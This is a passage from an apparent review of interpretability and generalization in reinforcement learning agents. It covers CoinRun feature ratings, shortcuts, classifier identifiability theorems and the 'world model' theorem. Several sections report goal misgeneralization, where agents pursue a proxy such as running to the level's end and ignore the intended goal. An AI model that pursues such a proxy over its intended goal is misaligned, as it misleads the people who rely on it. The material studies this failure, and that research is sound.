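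An earlier experiment with simulated robots had more success with visual variety. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train agents to move a robot arm to a red target. Some agents trained on a scene that always looked the same, while others trained on one where every surface except the target changed colour and texture at each step. Visualizations of the first layer showed simple, colourful patterns in the agents trained on the fixed scene, and more edge-like patterns with higher contrast in those trained on the changing one.

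To check this numerically, Dai and colleagues measured how orderly the filters were in 40 agents. They split each filter into waves of different frequencies and calculated the entropy, which is low when a few waves dominate and high when the filter resembles random noise. Entropy tended to be lower in agents trained on changing scenes, especially in the first layer. Visual variety therefore affected low-level features, as the diversity hypothesis predicts.

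The researchers also tested the agents with a red cube added to the scene as a distraction. One type of agent trained on the fixed scene then reached the target in only 26% of tests, compared with 99.5% without the cube. The same type of agent trained on changing scenes still succeeded in 97%. The first agent seems to have looked mainly for a large patch of red, which was no longer enough to identify the target once the cube was there.

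However, visualizations of the robot agents' value and policy outputs remained largely uninterpretable even with changing scenes, so the results are more compatible with those from CoinRun than they first appear. In both cases, visualization worked best in the first layer, and visual variety did not make it work throughout the network.

Adversarial training may also be worth a longer trial than it got in CoinRun. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested people's understanding of image classifiers, visualizations helped significantly more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one.

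### Does generalization produce nameable features?

In the CoinRun experiment, agents trained on more levels generally completed more unseen levels and had more nameable features. The researchers set the number of training levels, so it probably caused both changes, if the ratings are sound. The experiment does not show how the two changes are related.

Hilton and colleagues propose that variety leads to interpretable features "via generalization". The need to succeed during training on levels that the agent has seldom or never met could produce such features, which would then raise its score on unseen levels. The score cannot produce the features, because researchers measure it after training. But variety might also have two separate effects, improving the score through features that people cannot interpret while making other features easier to interpret.

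Better generalization didn't always come with more interpretable features. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the completion rate on unseen levels rose from 63% to 74%, while the share of interpretable features fell slightly, from 20% to 14%. Between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, the completion rate rose only from 90% to 99%, but the share of interpretable features more than doubled, from 35% to 85%. Perhaps an agent can complete many levels by running right and jumping at roughly suitable moments, and needs reliable detectors only for the rest. The ratings are so noisy that this explanation is only a guess.

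A better test would be to improve generalization while keeping the number of levels fixed. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) did this in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid world with four rooms. They trained DQN agents on the same 40 starting situations but had some make random moves for longer, so their training examples came from more parts of the rooms. The agents did about equally well in training, but those that had explored more did better from new starting positions, even in rooms with doorways in new places. Weltevrede and colleagues think the likely reason is better internal representations.

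Another way to do this is to train two agents together. In *The Meta-Representation Hypothesis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained two PPO agents on the same kind of game and added a penalty when their action probabilities differed on the same screen. The idea is that agents starting from different random weights will pick up different irrelevant details, so training them to agree should make them rely more on what matters. They tested this on games from Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun. With 500 training levels in each game, the paired agents generalised better than agents trained alone.

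Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why ignoring irrelevant details should help. They treat the screen as $f(s)$, where $s$ is the true state of the game and $f$ determines how it looks. An agent's sensitivity to appearance is the largest change in its action probabilities when the same state is drawn in two different ways:

$$R = \sup_{s,\, f,\, f'} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid f(s)),\; \pi(\cdot \mid f'(s))\big)$$

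$\pi$ is the policy, and $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If $R$ is zero, the agent's choices depend only on the true state. Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on performance across all appearances, which falls as $R$ rises unless training already covers every appearance. An agent with a high $R$ could still perform above this bound, so the proof does not show that such agents must generalise badly. The proof also concerns only the agent's choices, which could ignore appearance even if no unit inside the network were interpretable to humans.

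Neither group measured how interpretable their agents' features were. Applying the CoinRun ratings to these agents would test whether the pressure to generalise is what makes features interpretable. If it is, the agents that generalise better should have more interpretable features, even though the number of levels is the same. If they do not, the variety of levels must matter in some other way.

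### Tests in other games

Other researchers have confirmed that agents need varied levels to generalise, but few have tested whether this variety makes features easier to interpret. No other group appears to have repeated the CoinRun ratings with different numbers of levels.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, tested agents under conditions similar to those of Atari games. The agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, and each game started from the first level. They became good at the first few levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the order was random instead, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found a similar pattern in games with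 several players. The gap between scores on training levels and on new ones shrank substantially as the number of training levels rose from one to 10,000.

Varied levels are not always necessary, however. *Witness* (2026) describes a model trained by reward on puzzle games with fixed levels. The improvement carried over to new levels with the same rules, so the researchers decided to vary the rules instead. The model could already complete some levels before this training, which may be why it did not simply memorise the fixed levels. Variety in earlier training could have given it general features that it only had to adapt. If so, researchers applying the diversity hypothesis to such a model would have to consider everything it had trained on, not just the latest game.

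Some Atari agents may be counterexamples to the claim that variety is necessary. Ms. Pac-Man does not generate its mazes at random, yet DuPlessie found some interpretable features in agents trained on it. Such and colleagues found a submarine detector in an agent trained on Seaquest. But Atari games do have some variety, since enemies and the player's character can appear in many arrangements. Whether these cases contradict the hypothesis depends on how much variety is "enough", which Hilton and colleagues do not define. They list as an open question whether the amount needed can be predicted.

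### A controlled test with photographs

The most careful related experiment is in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), where Madan, Henry and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify both an object and the angle from which it was seen. One of their datasets has 15,000 computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of angle, making 25 combinations. They left some combinations out of training and used them for testing, so a network might have to recognise a Ford Thunderbird from the side after training only on front views of it.

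Madan and colleagues varied the number of combinations in training while keeping the number of images the same. Larger datasets are often more varied too, so this separated the effect of variety from the effect of size. With more combinations, the networks did somewhat worse on new images of familiar combinations but much better on unfamiliar ones. The CoinRun agents showed a similar but much smaller trade-off, completing a slightly smaller share of their training levels as the number of levels rose.

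The researchers also measured how specialised each unit in the last convolutional layer was. A unit for a type of car should respond to that car more than to others, and equally from every angle. They called the first property selectivity, $S$, and the second invariance, $I$:

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S I}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the unit's average activation for the car that activates it most, and $\bar a$ is its average for all other cars. $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest average activations for the preferred car across the different angles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The specialisation score, $\Gamma$, is high only if the unit is both selective and invariant. A unit with an activation of 1 for the Thunderbird from every angle, and 0 for other cars, scores 1. A unit that responds to the Thunderbird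 only from the front is perfectly selective, but its invariance is 0, so it scores 0. For units that respond mainly to the angle, the roles of car and angle are reversed.

This score is close to the definition of a meaningful feature, because a unit scores high only if it tracks one variable while others change. The scores rose steadily as the number of combinations increased, and so did accuracy on unfamiliar combinations. The experiment therefore supports the idea that variety produces general features, without relying on anyone's opinion of what a unit means.

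Madan and colleagues also compared a single network that identified both car and angle with two separate networks, one for each task, trained on the same data. The separate networks had more specialised units and were much more accurate on unfamiliar combinations of car and angle. Doubling the width of the single network made little difference, so the advantage did not come from having more units. This suggests that specialised units help a network generalise, although separating the networks may also have helped in other ways.

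The main limitation is that the networks were trained with labels for both car and angle. We would expect units near the output to track these variables, because training directly rewarded the network for identifying them. The CoinRun agent had no labels for saws or enemies, and an ImageNet classifier has none for curves. The experiment shows that variety makes features for labelled variables more general, but not that it produces features for unlabelled ones.

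Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks of the same design and found that a much larger training set did not make individual units noticeably easier to understand. The diversity hypothesis could still hold, because ImageNet may already be varied enough that adding more images makes little difference, just as the ratings in CoinRun stopped rising after 30,000 levels. A stronger test would be to train classifiers on the same number of much less varied photographs and measure whether people find their units harder to name.

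## Task relevance, correlation and shortcuts

CoinRun puts its walls, enemies and saws in different places in every level, but the coin is always at the far right. An agent can complete every level without detecting the coin, so training on more levels may not produce a feature for it. For a feature to form, two conditions must hold besides enough variety in the training data.

One condition is that a change in the variable changes which action is best or how much reward the agent can expect. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man may not have met this condition for some agents, because being caught carried no penalty.

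The other is that the variable changes independently of cues that are easier to detect. Suppose a ball is always level with a large paddle. The ball's position decides every point, but an agent that tracks the paddle will do just as well as one that tracks the ball.

### Shortcuts and overfitting

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right output in training but is not the variable the designer intended. In every situation that training can produce, an agent that follows a shortcut earns about as much reward as one that follows the intended variable, so the difference appears only in other situations.

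Overfitting is a different problem from learning a shortcut. An agent that overfits, like the CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels, does worse on new levels from the same generator. Training on more levels fixes this, but it doesn't remove a shortcut that works in every level the generator can make. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that an agent with enough levels and training time would learn a nearly optimal policy for all levels. Going right and avoiding obstacles could be such a policy.

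A small calculation shows when training could tell the two rules apart. Suppose the rule "reach the coin" always succeeds. The rule "go right" always succeeds when the coin is at the far right, and otherwise succeeds 55% of the time, because the character often runs into the coin on its way. (The 55% is realistic. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a script that only ran and jumped to the right, and it got a randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels.) If a share $p$ of the levels have a moved coin, the success rates differ by

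$$p \times (1 - 0.55) = 0.45\,p$$

| Levels with a moved coin | "Reach the coin" succeeds | "Go right" succeeds | Average number of levels until the rewards first differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | never |
| 0.1% | 100% | 99.96% | 2,222 |
| 2% | 100% | 99.1% | 111 |
| 10% | 100% | 95.5% | 22 |
| 100% | 100% | 55% | 2 |

Hilton and colleagues' agent failed about 0.7% of levels for all reasons combined. If 0.1% of coins were moved, the failures caused by "go right" would be hard to notice among these. They would slightly outnumber all of these failures if 2% of coins were moved.

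Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale total reward to between 0 and 1 and assume that training stops at a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward. A policy that follows the shortcut loses no reward on ordinary levels and at most 1 on levels where the shortcut fails. If those levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. So whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could end with this policy. The theorem does not establish how likely that is, which depends on what the network learns most easily.

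### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested what agents do when such a cue stops working. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of modified Procgen games, then changed one thing about the levels.

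| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin in a random reachable place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 tests) |
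| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The CoinRun agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had not just memorised its training levels. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, only 3.6 percentage points more than the script. They think its skill at avoiding obstacles may explain this advantage.

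Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of the 100,000 levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Larger shares reduced this further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

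The maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and made the region larger for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did gradually better, but they still used the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that heading to the corner still brings the agent close to any cheese placed near it.

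In the keys and chests game, the agent gets a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest uses up a key. With 5 keys and 10 chests, every key can earn a reward, so collecting them all is a good strategy, but with 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless. The agent sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it has. If it had a feature for keys, that feature apparently did not distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one.

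Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's value function. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the value estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the value function was highest just before the wall. The policy seems to have followed the rule "go right", while the value function depended on being next to the wall. This supports the concern that a search based on the value function, like that of Hilton and colleagues, can miss cues that affect only the agent's actions.

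These results make the diversity hypothesis more specific. The agents had 100,000 varied levels, but none had the coin anywhere other than the far right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding levels that separate the two automatically, using a second program that chooses levels where the agent's regret (the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets) is largest. An agent that always goes right has no regret when the coin is at the far right, so the program would keep choosing levels with the coin elsewhere until the agent learned to reach it. In their grid-world experiments, this kind of training produced less goal misgeneralization than random levels did, but did not always prevent it. It also requires a level generator that can move the coin.

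### Which cue an agent learns

When two cues predict the reward equally well, the network and the training procedure determine which one the agent learns. In the maze with a yellow line, agents seem to prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a less general explanation for this behaviour, based on training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

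The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue values. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red values, only the green ones or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most later chose a yellow gem over a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many chose the line. These agents had probably learned to look for green values, although they seemed to prefer the line's shape.

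In a version with a black background, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents, so the colour values probably don't fully explain their preferences. The original test was also biased towards the gem, because shrinking the image to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time.

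In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences more systematically. They trained agents with PPO to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 others trained on one goal and then another. The researchers tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

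The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence, and black had the weakest.

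They explain the results with a simple model. An object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on a goal raises both until the goal is valuable enough. More salient features gain value faster. In a simplified version with no confusion between features, each feature gains value in proportion to the square of its salience. If "cross" has a salience of 2 and "red" has 1, training on a red cross gives the shape 4/5 of the value and the colour 1/5.

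In the model, earlier training can also block later learning. If the next goal is a blue cross, "cross" already supplies 4/5 of the value needed. Only 1/5 remains to be divided, so "blue" gets 1/25 instead of the 1/5 it would get in a new agent. Brown and Young observed this pattern in the agents' choices. After training on the second goal, agents were also still attracted to colours and shapes from the first. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of the goals predicted the choices nearly as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation.

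An agent's preference for colour or shape probably depends on how the game draws its objects and on the network, just as the preference for texture in image classifiers depends partly on their training photographs. The two maze studies do not support a general rule that agents prefer one or the other. Brown and Young used one type of network and one random seed per agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that changing the seed alone can reverse a preference. Brown and Young also use "features" to mean properties of the objects that affect behaviour, and they did not check whether the networks contain units or directions that match those properties.

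### Simplified Atari games

Atari agents rely on shortcuts too. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, measured while an agent played at random. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the paddle, which is larger and may be easier to detect. Trained DQN agents easily beat the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent. Saliency maps did not reveal this dependence because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

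In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures in other games. They changed values in the console's memory to create new versions of games, most of them easier. In Freeway, for example, the cars stop moving, so the player can walk across the road. In Pong, the opponent stays still while the ball is approaching the agent.

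They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. They measured performance on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an expert human's score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}$$

The table shows how far the average score fell from the original games to the variations. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

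| Agent | Input | Fall in normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Screen | 1.3 |
| M-DQN, a later version of DQN | Screen | 1.4 |
| C51, which estimates a range of returns | Screen | 1.4 |
| i-DQN, another later version of DQN | Screen | 1.0 |
| PPO | Screen | 1.2 |
| IMPALA | Screen | 0.5 |
| OCCAM, two versions | Screen with the background removed | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| OC-NN, a neural network | Properties of objects | 0.6 |
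| SCoBots, decision trees | Properties of objects | 0.2 |

IMPALA still scored above the expert level on average, but its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also had people play. It used a more complex network than the other screen-based agents, so its advantage may not come from the algorithm. A small fall can also mean that an agent's score was already low. For SCoBots, however, the relative fall was below 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

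About 130 people recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People also already know what a stationary car is, while the agents had trained on only one game.

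Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. The Pong result supports this well, because the change affected one specific cue. Other results could equally reflect overfitting, since each agent had trained on a single game with little variety. For instance, one variation of Space Invaders moves the shields sideways by one to three pixels. An agent that has memorised exact screens might fail there without relying on any particular shortcut.

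Changes of colour hardly affected the agents that receive objects instead of pixels, but most changes to the rules or movements still lowered their scores considerably. These agents did not have to learn to detect the ball or a car, because the researchers supplied that information, but they could still learn to use the wrong object. A shortcut can therefore be a meaningful feature. A unit that tracks the opponent's paddle in Pong would be easy to name, but someone who expected the agent to rely on the ball would misjudge when it will fail.

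### Is the coin missing or ignored?

None of these failures proves that an agent lacks the relevant feature. The CoinRun agent may detect the coin but not use it to choose its actions. Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature in an agent trained with the coin always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed coins that had been moved slightly less often than it would have if it couldn't see them, so the coin may have had some effect on its actions even though training included no moved coins.

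Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for a representation of the coin inside a similar agent. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels where the coin had been moved. They also trained two helpers, each of which decided at every step whether the original agent or the expert should choose the action. One helper received the screen, while the other received only the activations of the original agent's second-to-last layer.

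The helper that received the screen called on the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when the coin was out of view. The other helper called on the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the original agent's activations do not represent the coin at all.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The coin was often on a ledge, so the helper may have learned its own shortcut even if the coin was decodable. The experiment also examined only one late layer. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in the middle of the network, and later layers could have discarded it.

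A linear probe would be a more direct test. A researcher could record screens from levels with coins in random places, and train a probe on each layer's activations to predict whether a coin is visible and where it is. Standard levels alone would not work, because the probe could predict the coin's position from the end wall. The researcher would need the usual comparisons with raw pixels and untrained networks, as well as a comparison with an agent trained with moved coins.

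If the probes did no better on the original agent than on untrained networks, but much better on the agent trained with moved coins, the original agent had probably not learned a coin feature. If they did well on both trained agents, the original agent probably represents the coin but ignores it. Shifting the activations along the direction that represents the coin would then show whether this representation affects the agent's actions. No one appears to have published this test for CoinRun.

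## What labels, rewards and predictions require a network to represent

In standard CoinRun levels, an agent that detects the coin and an agent that ignores it can give the same outputs. Training adjusts the weights only through the outputs, so it favors neither agent. The same reasoning applies to any latent variable. A network must keep two situations distinct through to its last layer if they require different outputs, but it may merge them if they require the same outputs. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, a representation used only to decide whether a drawer will open can leave out the drawer's texture but not the latch.

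An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, while an agent's value function outputs a single number. If a network with more outputs can represent fewer of its inputs the same way, this could partly explain why classifiers have more nameable features.

### How class probabilities reveal latent variables

Suppose that a photograph depends on a short list of latent variables $z$, and that the probability of each label $y$ depends on them as follows:

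$$p(y \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_y \cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z}}$$

Each label has its own weights $w_y$, so "leopard" might have large weights for fur and spots. A classifier turns the photograph into a list of activations $h$ in its last hidden layer, gives each label the score $u_y \cdot h$, and applies the softmax. The training penalty is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. In that case, dividing the probability of one label by that of another removes the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

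$$(u_y - u_k) \cdot h = (w_y - w_k) \cdot z$$

There is one such equation for every pair of labels. Together they have the form $Uh = Wz$. If the differences $w_y - w_k$ span the latent space, meaning that they can be combined to give any direction in it, the equations have a unique solution for $z$:

$$z = W^{+}U h$$

Here $W^{+}$ is a matrix that undoes $W$. Every latent variable is then a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe could recover it exactly.

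With two latent variables and three labels whose weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the state $z = (0.9, 0.1)$ gives the labels probabilities of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.22, while (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. A classifier that represented these states identically would get some probabilities wrong. With only the first two labels, the probabilities would depend on $z_1 - z_2$ alone, so the classifier could represent (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) identically. Recovering $d$ latent variables in this way requires at least $d + 1$ labels, so 1,000 labels could be enough for 999 variables.

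In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind from assumptions about how the data arise. Each class has a vector $v_c$ of length one, and each example's latent variables form a vector $z$, also of length one. Examples cluster around their class's vector with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c \cdot z}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the formula above, with $w_c = \kappa v_c$. The image must also be a continuous function of $z$, and different values of $z$ must produce different images. The network's last hidden layer must have as many dimensions as $z$, and training must reach the lowest possible penalty. Under these conditions, $h$ is a linear function of $z$.

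The labels don't need to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that gives each training image its own label and assigns the same label to altered copies of that image. The results depend on how the probabilities of the labels vary with $z$.

The theorem shows that the latent variables are decodable, but not that each has its own unit, because a linear function can mix them, as in the earlier example of fur and wheels. The theorem also does not identify the variables that a person would name. Rotating $z$ and all the class vectors together leaves every probability unchanged, so the rotated variables fit the theorem equally well.

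The argument also depends on uncertain labels, because the information about $z$ lies in how probable the wrong labels are. For example, a blurred photograph might show a leopard with probability 0.7 and a jaguar with probability 0.3. If every photograph's label were certain, a network could approach the lowest penalty by pushing the correct label's probability towards 1, and it could represent all leopard photographs identically.

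### Tests on generated data and photographs

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data that met their assumptions. They drew the latent variables at random, passed them through a fixed network to produce the data, and trained a classifier. They then used a linear probe to predict the latent variables of new examples. With five latent variables and 100 classes, $R^2$ was 0.998. With 20 latent variables it was 0.82, although 100 classes should be enough in theory. When $\kappa$ was raised from 10 to 50, $R^2$ was only 0.66. The method with one label per image showed a similar drop, which Reizinger and colleagues link to examples crowding around the class vectors.

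Next they trained classifiers to identify the category of an object in simple images, most of them computer-generated, and probed for other properties. In one dataset, the correlation between the object's true and predicted size was 0.21 for a probe on raw pixels and 0.99 for a probe on a ResNet-18. In a dataset of photographs of real objects, the correlation for vertical position rose from 0.44 to 0.71.

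The theorem does not explain why these classifiers kept information about an object's position. If position does not affect the probability of the object's category, a classifier could discard it without any penalty. The comparison with raw pixels also does not show how much training contributed, since an untrained network might also have made position easier to decode.

For photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which human annotators recorded factors such as brightness, texture and shape. They probed two ImageNet classifiers, with untrained networks as a control. Linear probes on the trained classifiers predicted most of the factors significantly better than chance. But probes could also predict some factors, such as whether an image was unusually dark, from raw pixels or an untrained network. They acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true latent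 variables behind the photographs. They also note that an object's pose doesn't fit their assumption about the shape of the latent space, because a full rotation returns the object to its starting pose.

### What a single value allows a network to merge

Now suppose that an agent's value function depends on the same two latent variables:

$$V = z_1 + z_2$$

The states (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a value of 1, so a network that outputs only the value can give them identical activations in its last hidden layer. The three-label classifier, however, had to distinguish them.

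In CoinRun, an agent that is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps has a value of about 0.90. So does an agent that is 10 steps from the coin but has a 9% chance of dying on a saw first. The value function can therefore treat the two screens as the same, even if only the second contains a saw. A network that estimates the probability of each possible return, as Rainbow does, would have to separate them, because only the first agent's return is certain. The published comparison of Rainbow with DQN is too small to show whether this gives Rainbow clearer features.

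One objection is that the network still has to calculate $z_1 + z_2$ from the pixels, and an earlier layer may have to calculate each variable first. If $z_1$ is the number of coins in the left half of the screen and $z_2$ the number in the right half, a convolutional layer could detect coins everywhere and a later layer could add them up. The earlier layer's map of coins would still contain both counts. This fits the findings in real agents. Hilton and colleagues found object features in the middle of their CoinRun agent, while Anand and colleagues probed the layer just before the outputs of their Atari agents and recovered less information than they did from an untrained network.

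However, earlier layers don't have to calculate the variables separately. The CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels seem to have memorized the values of positions in those levels, which does not require any layer to represent the coin or the saws.

An agent also has to choose actions, so it may need to separate states that have equal value. Suppose that moving left is best when $z_1$ is larger than $z_2$, and moving right is best otherwise. The agent must separate (0.9, 0.1) from (0.1, 0.9), even though their values are equal. It can still merge (0.9, 0.1) with (0.8, 0.2), because both have a value of 1 and moving left is best in both. The nine action probabilities of a CoinRun agent come from a softmax, like a classifier's, but reward constrains them less than labels constrain class probabilities. Labels set a correct value for every class probability, while an agent can earn high reward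 as long as the best action is very likely, and the relative probabilities of the other actions hardly matter.

A DQN agent has a stricter task because it must estimate a separate return for each action. With six actions, these estimates could depend on up to six latent variables in a way that lets a linear probe recover them all. But in many situations the actions have almost equal values, so a small error in the estimates may not reduce the agent's reward.

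The argument therefore establishes only the minimum that the last hidden layer must represent. An agent trained by reward can merge states that a classifier would have to separate, but it does not have to. Gradient descent may keep a variable that the outputs do not need, as it did with position in Reizinger and colleagues' classifiers. Adding outputs also does not guarantee features that people can name, because a network can separate two states in a way that no person can interpret.

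### Agents with many goals

An agent that has to pursue many different goals can merge fewer states. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can reconstruct a model of the environment from such an agent's behaviour.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as estimates of these probabilities, which are enough to simulate the environment. The agent receives a goal along with the state. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth,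 its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. For example, suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability $p$. A researcher tells the agent to pull the lever ten times and achieve one of two results: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these results. It cannot change $p$, so its best choice is the more likely result.

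If $p$ is 0.7, the chance that the door opens at most six times is 35%, and the chance that it opens at most seven times is 62%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to 6 and "at most $r$" from 7 onwards. From this switch, the researcher can calculate that $p$ is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without pulling the lever or looking inside the agent. More pulls would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, but Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If $\hat p$ is the estimate of a true probability $p$, then

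$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.075. This limit is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the limit at the same depth is about 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, more than four times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned how likely a rare hazard is.

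Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals. The average error of the reconstructed model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth $n$.

The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random and observe the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments they observe only in part. An agent that does well enough at these goals must therefore learn about its environment even if it chooses at random. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller set of goals, each combining only two sequences,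 is enough.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. If one action reaches the desired state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the best agent takes the first, as it would if the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at every such goal need not reveal anything about the size of the probabilities.

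The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed goal, however far ahead it has to plan, because the method compares an agent's choices under many goals. The CoinRun agent and every agent trained on a single Atari game are therefore excluded. If going right always leads to the reward, the agent can succeed without learning what would happen if it went left.

### Recoverable from behaviour or readable inside

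Even when the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent has features anyone could find. In the lever example, the agent could be a table with one entry for each value of $r$, containing "more" from 0 to 6 and "at most" from 7 to 10. The researcher could recover $p$ from the point where the entries change, but no single entry represents $p$. Richens and colleagues point out that the policy is a function of the network's activations, so the information recovered from the policy must pass through them. The activations may carry only a little of this information at a time, with a different part for each goal.

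The paper does not claim that the agent uses a world model to plan. It starts from a known list of states, which the agent observes directly, so the theorem concerns what an agent must learn about how states change, not how a network detects a saw or a ball in an image.

Conversely, an agent might represent its environment accurately but plan so badly that its choices reveal little about this representation. A probe could then find a world model that the behavioural method misses.

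Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970. They say the earlier theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller never acts at random. A controller that does the same thing in every state meets this condition without modelling anything, so on this reading the theorem does not support its common summary, that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it.

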